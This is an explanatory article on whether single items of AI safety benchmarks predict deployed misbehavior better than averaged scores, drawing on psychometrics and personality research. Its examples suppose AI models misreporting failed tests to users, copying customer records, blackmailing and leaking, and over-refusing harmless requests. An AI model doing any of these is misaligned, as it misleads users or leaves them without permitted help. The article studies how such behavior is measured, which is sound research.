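# Do single test items predict AI misbehavior better than overall alignment scores?

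## Items, overall scores and the behavior they are meant to predict

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts that researchers give to a language model (an AI system that writes text and, increasingly, operates software) to measure how often it does something harmful. Some prompts are single requests, such as a request for a phishing email. Others open a scenario of several turns in which the model has tools it could misuse. Many such benchmarks exist, and *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) draws on a review of 210. Developers cite the results when they release a model, and auditors use them to advise on deployment. They usually quote an average over hundreds or thousands of prompts.

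Models with the same average score on an alignment test can fail different items, and it is unclear whether those differences help predict how the models later behave. Personality psychologists face a similar problem with questionnaires, where the answer to one question may carry information that the overall trait score loses.

This example uses three invented models, A, B and C, and six items. An item is one scored prompt, question or scenario. A score of 1 means the model behaved safely, and a 0 means it did not.

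| Model | Phishing email | Poison recipe | Copyrighted lyrics | Harassing message | Failed test | Customer records | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

In the last two items, the model works as a coding agent. In one, its program fails a test and it has to tell the user. In the other, it comes across customer records it has no need to copy. Models A and B have the same average score, 0.67. Model A printed the lyrics and wrote the harassing message, while model B told the user that its broken code worked and copied the records.

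Now suppose all three go on sale as coding agents, and A misreports failed tests in 1% of its jobs, B in 6% and C in 5%. This later behavior is the outcome (psychologists call it the criterion) that a test result is supposed to predict. The "failed test" column distinguishes A from B, which the average doesn't, and it also correctly groups C with B.

However, such a column can easily appear by chance. Three results of 0 or 1 can form eight patterns, so if every entry in the table were a coin toss, at least one of the six columns would be 1, 0, 0 about 55% of the time.

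Stanford AIMS Lab, which publishes a textbook on AI measurement, calls this kind of table a response matrix. It has one row per model and one column per item, and the entries may also be fractions or blanks. Every benchmark run produces a response matrix, but evaluators routinely discard it once they have the average. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) proposes ending this practice.

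### From a prompt to a composite score

*HELM Safety*, a public leaderboard from Stanford, is a convenient example because it describes each scoring step. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) ran 24 models through five benchmarks. One prompt asks for an email that will persuade a named woman to click on a link. Two other language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, act as judges and grade how harmless the reply is, and the mean of their grades is the item score. (The social bias benchmark is multiple choice and needs no judge.) Each benchmark's score is the mean of its item scores, and the composite score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the mean of the five benchmark scores.

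Evaluators can also stop halfway and average within categories. HarmBench, the hardest of the five, contains direct harmful requests, requests set inside a longer context, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. When Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, took the response matrix from a later release of HELM Safety, they had 81 models and 398 usable HarmBench items, of which 199 were direct, 99 contextual and 100 about copyright. They counted an item as passed only if both judges gave the top grade on a five-point rubric. The leaderboard itself reports one HarmBench number. (Stanford put the software behind it into maintenance mode on June 1, 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*.)

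Each averaging step gives items weights, whether or not anyone chose them. The composite weights its five benchmarks equally, including HarmBench, which has 400 items in the later release, and SimpleSafetyTests, which has 100. One HarmBench item therefore counts for 1/2,000 of the composite, and one SimpleSafetyTests item for 1/500. Kaiyom and colleagues mention that GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B refused every request in SimpleSafetyTests except one, for an email persuading strangers to send the writer money. That lapse could have lowered each model's composite score by at most 0.002.

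Another difficulty is that an item's score depends on the judge as much as on the prompt. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, scored the same replies from 13 open models with the scoring procedures of five benchmarks. For replies to the prompts from one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, that benchmark's own scorer marked 97% unsafe. Another scorer, which requires specific harmful detail, marked 12% unsafe, and the other three marked between 29% and 45%.

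A score of 1 also doesn't always mean the same behavior. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) assembles eight benchmarks in which a 1 generally means that the model refused a harmful request. In OR-Bench-Hard, which tests for excessive caution, a 1 means that the model answered a harmless request that looks dangerous. The judges that assign these scores range from a search for set phrases to a full language model. So when an item seems to predict something, the finding applies to that prompt as scored by that judge, and a different judge could undo it.

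### The statistical terms

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models and compared the scores with results on outside tests. Their paper, *Safety, or Just Capability?*, provides figures for most of the terms used here.

Correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to +1. In this study, the models' scores on two tests of academic knowledge correlated +0.60 with their success at simulated retail customer-service tasks. These are rank correlations, which use only the order of the models. Squaring a correlation gives the variance explained, or R². Here R² is 0.36, so knowledge accounts for 36% of the differences between the models' ranks on the retail tasks.

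Reliability is the consistency of a measurement. One way to check it is to split a test in two and see whether both halves rank the models similarly. The halves of a test on blackmail and leaking in fictional scenarios agreed only moderately, at 0.70. That much noise limits how well anything can predict the test's results.

A score is valid if the inferences people draw from it are sound. A test can be reliable without being valid. In R-Judge, one of the four benchmarks, a model labels stored records of agents at work as safe or unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would be perfectly consistent. It would also score 0.690 on the benchmark's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models with usable results, even though those five can tell safe from unsafe to some degree.

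Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* takes a stricter definition of validity from the psychometrician Denny Borsboom. Under this definition, a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause the differences in test results. An item doesn't have to meet this standard to predict an outcome, and may do so even if nobody can say what attribute it measures.

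Incremental validity is the accuracy that a predictor adds to predictors already in use. Wang and colleagues tested how much AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks, adds to the knowledge scores in predicting resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They removed what the knowledge scores accounted for from the models' ranks on AgentHarm and on jailbreak resistance, then correlated the remainders. The correlation was +0.72 across 19 models, which means AgentHarm accounted for about half of the remaining variance in jailbreak resistance ranks. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from +0.17 to +0.97 when they resampled the developers.

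Testing on held-out models means fitting a prediction rule to some models and judging it only on others. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did this 20 times, each time fitting to a random 75% of their models and testing on the remaining 25%. Stewart and colleagues instead held out 20% of the individual entries in their matrix. Their statistical model therefore had to fill gaps in the rows of AI models already included in its fitting data. This is easier than predicting a new row, and it provides little evidence of how well the method would work on a newly released model.

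The precaution matters because patterns seen in a few models often disappear when more are tested. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between one of the R-Judge measures and safety on AgentHarm, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was +0.02 with 18 models.

### Three things called prediction

Researchers use "prediction" to mean three things: estimating a benchmark's full score from a few of its items, predicting results on another test, and predicting behavior after release.

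Estimating overall scores from a few items saves money. AIR-Bench 2024 uses 5,694 prompts to test each model. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) used an algorithm to choose each model's prompts one at a time, based on its results so far. After six prompts, the ranking of 10 held-out models correlated 0.91 with the ranking from the full benchmark. With six random prompts, the correlation was about 0.73. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed roughly ten items to recover the rankings on HarmBench and two other benchmarks, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94.

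These results are sound, but they all concern predicting the average itself. The algorithm favors items with high discrimination, which are the items that most sharply separate models high and low on the dimension the benchmark measures. In practice, those are items that agree with the total. An item that models fail in a different pattern has low discrimination, yet it might predict something the total misses. A short test can therefore reproduce the composite almost perfectly while leaving out the items of most interest here. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also note that recovering a benchmark from fewer items does not show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment.

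Predicting results on one test from results on another is harder. Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared how different benchmarks rank the same models within one category of harm. The rankings correlated 0.84 on average for fraud and deception but only 0.29 for privacy, although all the benchmarks drew their categories from the usage policies of major AI providers. A model's privacy score on one benchmark is therefore a poor predictor of its privacy score on another.

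The choice of outcome matters just as much. AgentHarm's figure of +0.72 was for jailbreaks. With the same adjustment for knowledge, it was +0.13 for blackmail and leaking and −0.23 for success at the retail tasks, and with 19 models neither of these can be distinguished from zero. AgentHarm and the jailbreak test both score compliance with harmful requests, so they agree partly because they measure nearly the same thing.

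Most people who read a safety score want to know how the model will behave after release. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe an "evaluation gap", in which results on tests before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world. Evidence to close that gap has to come from real use. For example, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecast rates of misbehavior in ChatGPT and then checked them against actual traffic. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) gives the general principle that a claim needs stronger evidence the further it goes beyond what the test measures. By that standard, a good result on another test is useful but cannot replace a check against deployment.

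### The question in exact form

Does adding item results to the overall score improve predictions of a specified outcome for models that were not used in the fitting?

With the six invented items, the comparison is between two rules. Let *S* be a model's composite score and *x*₁ to *x*₆ its item scores:

composite rule: predicted outcome = *a* + *b* · *S*

item rule: predicted outcome = *a* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₆*x*₆

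Because *S* is the average of the six item scores, the composite rule is the item rule with every weight equal to *b*/6. For simple rules like these, the question is therefore whether unequal weights predict better than equal ones. Relying on a single item is the extreme case, in which that item gets all the weight. A single item may well predict worse than the composite and still improve the prediction when an evaluator uses both, so comparing them separately is not enough to settle the question.

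On the models used for fitting, the item rule always fits at least as well as the overall score, because the usual method, least squares, picks the best-fitting weights and equal weights are always among the options. With three models and the six items in the table, it can match any three outcomes exactly, even random ones.

The two rules can be told apart only by testing them on held-out models. There, R² is 1 minus the rule's total squared error divided by the total squared error from always guessing the average outcome. If the composite rule has an R² of 0.30 and the item rule 0.36, using the items has added 0.06. The item rule may also score lower than the composite rule, even below zero, if it reflects chance patterns in the models it was fitted to.

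An evaluator has to name the outcome before starting the fitting. With 400 items and a dozen possible outcomes, there are 4,800 item-outcome pairs, and some of them will match by chance.

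## When averaging removes noise and when it removes information

In the invented example, model A may have written the harassing message because it tends to comply with harmful requests in general. It may instead be especially likely to comply with that kind of request, or with the evaluator's wording of it. The result may also have been chance, because language models choose their words partly at random, and model A might refuse if the evaluator ran the same prompt again.

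The psychologist Charles Spearman separated test scores into parts like these in 1904, in his work on mental ability. In the modern notation that Revelle (2023), in *The seductive beauty of latent variable models*, sets out, an item score is a sum:

item score = λ · *g* + *s* + *e*

Here *g* is the model's level on whatever all the items have in common, and λ is how strongly this item reflects it. Psychologists call *g* a factor, an unobserved dimension inferred from how results on different items rise and fall together. The unique part, *s*, is specific to this item and stays the same each time the model takes it. The random error, *e*, changes from run to run.

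Averaging many items keeps the shared part at full strength, because it is the same in every item. The unique parts and the errors differ from item to item, so they largely cancel out, both shrinking by the same proportion. Whether this helps depends on the outcome being predicted.

If the outcome depends only on *g*, the items' unique parts help predict it no more than the errors do. If the items also measure *g* equally well, no other weighting of them can predict better than the plain average, so averaging loses no useful information. But if the outcome also depends on an item's unique part, averaging removes most of that useful information.

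### How fast the noise shrinks

Suppose every item has a variance of 1 and every pair of items correlates *r*. Then *r* is also the part of each item's variance that comes from *g*, and 1 − *r* is the rest. In an average of *k* items the shared variance is still *r*, while the rest has shrunk to (1 − *r*)/*k*. The reliability of the average is the shared variance divided by the total:

reliability = *r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*) = *k* · *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) · *r*)

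This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910. If the items correlate 0.2 on average, a single item has a reliability of 0.20, while the average of five has 0.56, of 20 has 0.83 and of 100 has 0.96. Another 100 items of the same kind would rank the models almost identically.

The formula treats everything the items don't share as noise, including what is unique to each item. Revelle argues that psychologists long took this too literally and read the low correlations between questionnaire items as a sign of large random errors. In his example of nine yes-or-no questions about impulsivity, answers to different questions correlated only 0.11 on average, but answers to the same question several weeks apart correlated 0.52. Roughly 11% of the variance in an answer was therefore shared with the other questions, 41% was stable but unique to the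 question, and 48% was error or real change.

Cronbach (1947), in *Test "Reliability"*, distinguished four quantities called reliability and warned that they are not interchangeable. The coefficient of equivalence is the agreement between two sets of similar items, and it treats the parts unique to each item as noise. Those parts count as signal in the coefficient of stability, which is the agreement between two sittings of the same test. An evaluator can estimate both for language models by comparing two sets of similar prompts and by running the same prompts twice. If the two runs agree far better than the two sets do, the items have stable unique parts, though these may still be irrelevant to any outcome of interest.

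### An example with 100 items

Take a test of 100 items, each standardized, which means rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1:

*x*ⱼ = √0.2 · *g* + √0.8 · *u*ⱼ

The term *u*ⱼ is the part of item *j* that the other items don't share. For now, we assume that all of it is stable. Any two items correlate 0.2, so the composite score has the reliability of 0.96 calculated above.

Let item 1 be the scenario in which a coding agent's program fails a test. The outcome, *y*, is how dependably the model tells customers about failed tests after release. It depends equally on general safety and on what is unique to item 1:

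*y* = 0.4 · *g* + 0.4 · *u*₁ + noise

The noise has a variance of 0.68, which brings the variance of *y* to 1. Since *g* and *u*₁ each contribute 0.16, even knowing both perfectly would explain only 32% of the variance in *y* between models.

The composite has a variance of 0.2 + 0.8/100 = 0.208. Its covariance with *y* is 0.4 · √0.2 + 0.4 · √0.8/100, or about 0.182. Dividing this by the square root of 0.208 gives a correlation of 0.40, so the composite explains 16% of the variance in *y*, almost exactly what *g* alone contributes. Adding more items of the same kind would not help, because the composite already measures *g* nearly perfectly and contains almost none of *u*₁.

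Item 1 alone correlates 0.4 · √0.2 + 0.4 · √0.8 = 0.54 with the outcome and explains 29% of its variance. It is a poor measure of *g*, with a reliability of 0.20, but it predicts this outcome much better than the composite does.

The best possible weighting of all 100 items explains 32%. It gives item 1 about 105 times the weight of any other item. The other 99 still matter because together they measure *g* more accurately than item 1 can, and their combined weight nearly equals item 1's. Since those 99 items have equal weights, an evaluator could get the same result from just the composite score and the score on item 1.

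If the outcome doesn't depend on *u*₁, so that *y* = 0.4 · *g* + noise, the composite still explains 15% of the variance in *y*, but item 1 explains only 3%. No weighting of the items then improves on the plain average. The table shows these cases and two others, with the total variance of *y* kept at 1.

| What the outcome depends on besides 0.4 · *g* | Composite alone | Item 1 alone | Best weighting |
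|---|---|---|---|
| No unique part | 15% | 3% | 15% |
| 0.2 · *u*₁ | 16% | 13% | 20% |
| 0.4 · *u*₁ | 16% | 29% | 32% |
| All 100 unique parts equally, 0.4 in total | 22% | 5% | 22% |

In the second row, item 1 predicts worse than the composite but still improves the prediction when the evaluator uses both. Item 1 predicts better than the composite once the weight on *u*₁ exceeds about 0.24. In the last row, the outcome depends equally on the unique parts of all the items, so an equally weighted average is again the best predictor.

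Riet van Bork, Mijke Rhemtulla and Denny Borsboom give an everyday example of that last case in a 2016 commentary in the *European Journal of Personality*. The time it takes to find an empty seat on a train depends on the total number of passengers, which is the composite here, so someone who knows that total learns nothing more from the number of women on board. If the outcome is instead the number of high heels on the train, the number of women adds a great deal to what the same total provides.

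The example favors item 1 by assuming that *u*₁ contains no random error. Suppose instead that half of *u*₁'s variance is error, and only the stable half affects the outcome, again with a weight of 0.4. Item 1 then explains 19% rather than 29%, and the best weighting 24% rather than 32%. An evaluator can reduce this error by running item 1 several times. If the errors are independent from run to run, averaging ten runs raises item 1's share from 19% to 29%. Averaging over different prompts also reduces the error, *e*, but it shrinks the stable part, *s*, as well.

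These calculations also use the true weights, which in practice evaluators would have to estimate, often from a few dozen models.

### The case for aggregation

Psychologists had a practical reason to prefer averages. In the 1960s and 1970s, critics of personality research pointed out that a person's behavior on one occasion poorly predicted their behavior on another. Seymour Epstein replied that single occasions are too noisy. *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency* recounts how he showed in 1979, for several kinds of behavior, that reliability rises as researchers average over more occasions, which is known as the aggregation principle. The paper also credits James Jaccard with showing in 1974 that behavior is much more predictable when the outcome is itself an aggregate.

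*Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate* concludes that both sides of the debate were right. Traits predict a person's typical behavior over long periods very well, but they predict behavior at a given moment only weakly. A developer who wants to know how often a model will misreport failed tests over a million jobs is asking about a long-run rate, so chance variation in the outcome is small. Averaging over many jobs makes the outcome more reliable, but it remains narrow because it still concerns one kind of behavior in one kind of work.

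Epstein argued that appropriate aggregation reduces the error that comes from unrepresentative situations, occasions, judges and items, but that inappropriate aggregation can lose information and even lower reliability and validity. He still concluded that single items are usually too unreliable and too narrow to measure a broad trait. This is a strong argument against using one prompt to measure a model's general safety, but a weaker one against using it to predict one specific behavior, since a measure of that behavior doesn't need to be broad.

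Single-item results are also easy to misread. In another of the 2016 commentaries, Angus Clark, Emily Durbin and Brian Hicks point out that one item may correlate more strongly with an outcome than another simply because it is more reliable or better written. For example, a prompt that judges score consistently could look more predictive than one with vague scoring rules, even if both test equally important behavior.

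Equal weights often work well even when they are not quite right, which is another argument for averages. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, predicted how professors at the University of Oregon would rate 111 graduate students in psychology. He used three predictors: an entrance exam, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college. Weights fitted to half of the students gave a correlation of 0.38 with the ratings when he tested them on others, while equal weights gave 0.48. According to Dawes, fitted weights may need 15 or 20 cases per predictor before they do better than equal ones.

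Combining predictors can also reveal a relationship that none of them shows alone. Dawes and his colleagues asked 27 people to record how often they made love and how often they argued with their partners. Neither rate on its own had a statistically significant correlation with how happy the people said they were. But the rate of lovemaking minus the rate of arguments correlated 0.40 with reported happiness.

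But equal weights worked in these cases because someone had first chosen sensible predictors and knew whether each one was positively or negatively related to the outcome. Dawes stresses that people are good at choosing predictors and bad at combining them. A safety benchmark with hundreds of prompts meets this condition only if nearly all of the prompts are related to the outcome. In the 100-item example, every prompt is related to the outcome in the expected direction, but equal weights still miss half of what the items could explain because the outcome depends so much on one item.

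### Broad tests and narrow outcomes

Testing time is limited, so an evaluator has to choose between covering many subjects roughly and covering a few accurately. Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser discussed this choice in their 1957 book *Psychological Tests and Personnel Decisions*, using two terms from communication theory: bandwidth for a test's range and fidelity for its accuracy. With 100 prompts, for example, an evaluator could measure 20 kinds of misbehavior with five prompts each, or one kind with all 100. If prompts of the same kind correlate 0.2, each of the 20 short scores has a reliability of 0.56, and the single long score has a reliability of 0.96. Which test is better depends on how many different decisions the evaluator will use it for.

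Personality psychologists later turned this into an argument about how broadly to measure traits. Ones and Viswesvaran (1996), in *Bandwidth-Fidelity Dilemma in Personality Measurement for Personnel Selection*, reviewed the evidence on hiring and defended broad measures. They wanted to predict job performance, which covers many kinds of behavior, and they argued that the supposed advantages of narrow measures came mainly from statistical artifacts.

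The usual reply is that broad tests predict job performance better because job performance is a broad outcome. *Causal Unity of Broader Traits is an Illusion* (Asendorpf, 2016) describes some consensus on this idea, which it calls the symmetry principle: traits are better at predicting outcomes that match them in breadth. The two arguments are compatible. Ones and Viswesvaran's case resembles the last row of the table, where many unique parts affect the outcome about equally. In the third row, the outcome is narrow and the average predicts it poorly.

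Asendorpf argues that an outcome's breadth depends more on how many causes it has than on how complex it is to measure. His example is a 1959 study of which psychiatric patients would relapse after leaving the hospital. The best predictor was the thickness of a patient's file in inches, ahead of the diagnosis and the staff's judgments. Relapse is easy to record, but it has many causes, and a thick file reflected many of them. The thickness didn't explain why patients relapsed, so it gave doctors no idea what to treat.

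The same reasoning applies to the outcomes that AI tests are meant to predict. An outcome like "any violation of the developer's usage policy" has many separate causes, so a broad composite may predict it well. "Tells the user that broken code works" probably has fewer causes, so a closely matched scenario is more promising. But even this outcome could depend on several things, such as whether the model notices the failure and whether its instructions reward finishing quickly. A similar topic doesn't guarantee that an item matches an outcome, so the match has to be tested.

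A single question can also be broad. In the same set of commentaries, Benjamin Chapman cites the question "In general, how would you rate your health?" The answer predicts death so well that researchers often treat it as a health outcome. The person answering has presumably combined many facts about their body into one judgment. Likewise, one long scenario for an AI agent might draw on several tendencies and so be a broader test than a hundred short requests for phishing emails, which might all draw on the same tendency.

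### Consistent tests can predict worse

Developers often improve a test by dropping items that don't agree with the rest. This raises reliability, but it can make prediction worse. Revelle and Garner (2024), in *Revisiting old ideas for scale construction*, compare the Spearman–Brown formula with a formula for how well a composite of *k* items predicts an outcome:

correlation with outcome = *k* · *v* / √(*k* + *k* · (*k* − 1) · *r*)

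Here *v* is the average correlation between an item and the outcome, and *r* is again the average correlation between items. Because *r* appears only in the denominator, the composite becomes less predictive as items overlap more, if *v* stays the same. Ten items that each correlate 0.20 with the outcome and 0.20 with one another form a composite that has a reliability of 0.71 and correlates 0.38 with the outcome. If the items correlate only 0.05 with one another, the composite's reliability falls to 0.34, but its correlation with the outcome rises to 0.53.

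Revelle shows the same effect in real answers to ten questions about household tasks. Five cover tasks such as ironing and sewing on buttons, and five cover tasks such as changing fuses and shoveling snow. The two groups are nearly uncorrelated, but both are related to the respondent's gender. Scales made from either group alone correlated between 0.52 and 0.58 with gender. A scale made from all ten questions correlated 0.74 with gender, even though a single factor accounted for only 15% of the scale's variance. Just two questions, one from each group, together correlated 0.67.

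These results favor averaging dissimilar items, although test developers usually aim to average similar ones. An average of dissimilar items predicts well if each item adds different information about the outcome. Shortening a safety benchmark could remove that information.

### Items that cancel out

Revelle's ten-question scale predicts gender only because he reversed the scores on the second group of tasks before adding them up. People who often iron are more likely to be women, and people who often change fuses are more likely to be men. Without the reversal, the two groups of questions would cancel each other out, and the sum of the same ten answers would correlate only about 0.04 with gender, based on the correlations he prints.

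Safety tests have this problem when they combine refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones. In a benchmark with 50 requests of each kind, a model might earn a point for each harmful request it refuses and each harmless one it answers. A model that refuses everything would then score 0.50, as would a model that answers everything. Yet the first would be useless to a nurse with a question about overdoses, and the second would be far more dangerous if criminals used it.

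In this case, the average measures how well the model tells the two kinds of request apart. It doesn't reflect the model's overall readiness to refuse, because greater readiness raises half of the scores and lowers the other half. An evaluator can recover that information by reporting the two halves separately. Reversing the scores in one half before averaging would measure readiness to refuse, but no longer how well the model tells the requests apart. The analysis of safety benchmark items examines how strongly real models trade one kind of error for the other.

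Effects can also cancel within a single trait. Anna Baumert, Manfred Schmitt and Gabriela Blum describe an invented case in which extraversion makes people both more sociable, which helps them find a partner, and more domineering, which drives partners away. Extraversion could then have no overall correlation with being married, despite affecting it in two ways. Likewise, the items in a composite may still be relevant to an outcome that the composite fails to predict.

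### Rare failures and accidental weights

An average counts every failure equally. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 prompts. One model fails a single prompt, by helping an attacker shut down a hospital's computers, and scores 0.999. Another fails 20, by reproducing copyrighted songs, and scores 0.980. The first model ranks as safer, although most people would want to know about the hospital failure first.

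Easy prompts make such failures harder to see. Prompts that every model passes don't change the ranking, but they shrink the gaps between scores. If two models differ by 10 percentage points on 100 hard prompts, adding 900 prompts that both pass reduces the difference to 1 point.

Rare failures also have little effect on the ranking, because the influence of a pass-or-fail item depends partly on how much its results vary between models. The standard deviation is 0.50 for an item that half of the models fail and 0.14 for an item that one model in 50 fails. The 100-item example avoided this difference by standardizing every item, but benchmarks normally average raw scores. Evaluators could give severe failures more weight or report them separately, but either choice requires a judgment about severity. A failure that only one model has shown also provides little basis for estimating what it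 predicts.

Categories with more items count for more in an average. Copyright has 100 of the 398 HarmBench items that Stewart and colleagues analyzed, so it gets a quarter of the weight. A model that passes 30% of the copyright items and 90% of the others would average 75%, while a model that passes 95% of the copyright items and 70% of the others would average 76%. If HarmBench had 20 copyright items instead of 100, the first model would score higher, with 86% to the second's 72%.

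Writing more prompts in the same proportions would not solve this. Items in one category often share something that the rest of the benchmark lacks, which psychologists call a group factor. Averaging over more prompts shrinks the influence of anything unique to one prompt. But a group factor affects a fixed fraction of the prompts, so its influence on the average stays the same however long the test is. A longer benchmark that still gave copyright a quarter of the weight would only measure the same mixture more precisely.

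## What personality psychology found when it predicted outcomes from single items

The example with 100 items assumed that an outcome depended on the unique part of one item. Over the past decade, personality psychologists have tested whether this is true of real outcomes. They predicted people's education, weight, drinking and deaths from questionnaires, first using trait scores and then using the individual answers.

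Individual answers usually predict outcomes better than overall scores do, often by a small margin. René Mõttus, a psychologist at the universities of Edinburgh and Tartu, is an author of every data analysis described below except one small Swedish study, so there has been little independent replication. But the data come from many separate surveys, most of which other teams collected.

### Domains, facets and nuances

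Most modern personality questionnaires measure five broad traits, known as the Big Five: neuroticism, extraversion, openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness. Psychologists call these traits domains and divide each one into narrower traits called facets. The Big Five Inventory–2, for example, has 60 items, such as "Keeps things neat and tidy". People rate each item on a five-point scale for how well it describes them. Each domain has 12 items, split into three facets of four.

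In 2015 the psychologist Robert McCrae proposed a level below facets, which he called nuances. A nuance is usually measured by one item, but two items can reflect the same nuance. *The finer details?* (Stewart, Mõttus and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the questionnaire's four items on trust. Finding fault with others, having a forgiving nature and being suspicious of people's intentions probably reflect three different nuances. The fourth, assuming the best about people, may just be the reverse of suspicion.

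Safety benchmarks such as HarmBench have a similar structure, with categories of request between the overall score and the items.

### The standard test

Seeboth and Mõttus (2018), in *Successful explanations start with accurate descriptions*, used data from a long-running study of British people born in one week of March 1958. At about age 50, 8,719 of them completed a 50-item questionnaire. The researchers chose 40 outcomes, including income, education, voting and volunteering, and took 35 of them from a survey about five years later.

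They put a random three-quarters of the people in a training set and the rest in a validation set. On the training set, they fitted one rule to predict an outcome from the five domain scores and another to predict it from the 50 items. They then applied both rules to the validation set and squared the correlation between the predicted and actual outcomes. They repeated this with 100 random splits and averaged the results. The squared correlation is slightly more lenient than the R² defined earlier, because errors that shift or stretch all the predictions equally don't lower it, and it can't fall below zero.

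A rule with 50 weights can easily fit chance patterns, so they used elastic net, a form of regression that penalizes large weights. Leaving out some constants, it chooses the weights *w*ⱼ that minimize

squared error + λ · (*a* · Σ|*w*ⱼ| + (1 − *a*) · Σ*w*ⱼ²)

Penalizing the sum of absolute weights pushes the weights of weak predictors to exactly zero. Penalizing the sum of squared weights spreads weight across overlapping predictors instead of arbitrarily picking one. The researcher sets the mix of the two penalties, *a*, between 0 and 1. The software chooses the penalty's strength, λ, by dividing the training set into ten parts, repeatedly fitting the rule to nine and testing it on the tenth, and keeping the value that predicts best.

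Seeboth and Mõttus also checked whether 50 items might predict better than five domain scores just because there are more of them. They simulated 9,000 people whose outcomes depended only on five broad traits. There, the domain scores predicted better than the items in 83% of cases, and the items were on average 96% as accurate. The procedure therefore slightly favors domain scores when they contain all the useful information.

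In the real data, items predicted 37 of the 40 outcomes better than domains did. On average, items explained 5.45% of the variance and domains explained 4.18%. The difference was largest for education (21.2% against 13.6%), while items and domains predicted high blood pressure and a partner's age about equally well.

### Results from three more countries

Stewart and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance and repeated the test with facets included. In two surveys of about 3,000 people each, 6,126 American adults completed the 60-item questionnaire and answered questions about 53 outcomes, from life satisfaction to risky driving and criminal behavior. The researchers fitted each rule to 67% of the people and tested it on the other 33%, again with 100 random splits. Domains explained 16.6% of the variance in the outcomes on average, facets 18.0% and items 20.9%. Items were the best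 predictors for 51 of the 53 outcomes, and facets for the other two.

The item-based predictions were also more specific. A rule trained to predict one outcome often predicts others too, because desirable traits tend to go with desirable outcomes. Stewart and colleagues measured this on a scale where 1 means a rule's predictions fit other outcomes as well as the rules trained for those outcomes do. In the first survey, domain-based predictions averaged 0.45 and item-based predictions 0.31. In the second, the averages were 0.34 and 0.24. Specific predictions help people who need to know which problems to expect, as well as how many.

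The five items that correlated most strongly with criminal behavior, at between 0.20 and 0.27, were about behaving irresponsibly, starting arguments, being unforgiving, being cold and leaving a mess. These items belong to several facets and domains, so no standard trait score combines them.

The largest gain in a big sample comes from Estonia. In *Leveraging a more nuanced view of personality*, a 2022 working paper, Mõttus, Bates and colleagues analyzed 3,561 people's answers to a questionnaire with 240 items and 30 facets. A partner, friend or relative also completed the questionnaire for 3,241 of them. The ten outcomes included education, body mass index, smoking, exercise and diet. Averaged over 500 random splits, the median variance explained was 4.2% for domains, 5.9% for facets and 9.7% for items. Items predicted better than domains for all ten outcomes, and better than facets for all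 except how often people ate sweets.

Nielsen and Kajonius (2024), in *Beyond the Big Five factors*, reported much higher figures from 440 Swedish volunteers who answered 120 items online. On average, domains explained 12% of the variance in six outcomes, facets 22.5% and items 34%. Each outcome was measured by a single question about the person's own life, such as how much they enjoyed their job. Nielsen and Kajonius acknowledged that the sample was small and that some outcomes closely resembled the personality items.

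Items explained 42% of the variance in self-rated empathy, but agreeableness, the domain that includes sympathy, oddly correlated −0.09 with it. The study's results point in the same direction as those of the other studies, but its large percentages are poor evidence of how much items usually add.

The table gives the mean variance explained in each study. The last column is the approximate number of people in the training set for each item.

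| Sample | People | Items | Outcomes | Domains | Facets | Items' result | People per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 8,719 | 50 | 40 | 4.2% | not tested | 5.5% | 131 |
| United States | 6,126 | 60 | 53 | 16.6% | 18.0% | 20.9% | 34 |
| Estonia | 3,561 | 240 | 10 | 3.7% | 6.4% | 10.5% | 11 |
| Sweden | 440 | 120 | 6 | 12% | 22.5% | 34% | 2.5 |

### Removing the broad traits from the items

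Each item contains information about its domain and facet, as well as a part unique to that item. To separate the two, Stewart and colleagues used regression to predict each item from the 15 facet scores, leaving the item out of its own facet's score. They kept only the residual, the part the facets could not predict. Together, the 60 residuals explained 20.0% of the variance in the outcomes, almost as much as the 20.9% explained by the original items. They concluded that the information about outcomes is often in the items' unique parts.

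This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the procedure removes the broad traits from each item separately but not from the whole set. Suppose there are three standardized items, and each pair correlates 0.2. The residual of the first item is *x*₁ − (*x*₂ + *x*₃)/6, which is uncorrelated with the sum of the other two. The other residuals have the same form, so adding all three gives

(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃) − 2 · (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃)/6 = ⅔ · (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃)

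The residuals sum to two-thirds of the total score, so a rule that uses all of them can rebuild the composite that the researchers meant to remove. Rebuilding it takes large weights, which the elastic net penalty discourages but doesn't prevent. Such rebuilding may also be why the facets still explained 18.0% after the researchers removed the domains from them in the same way.

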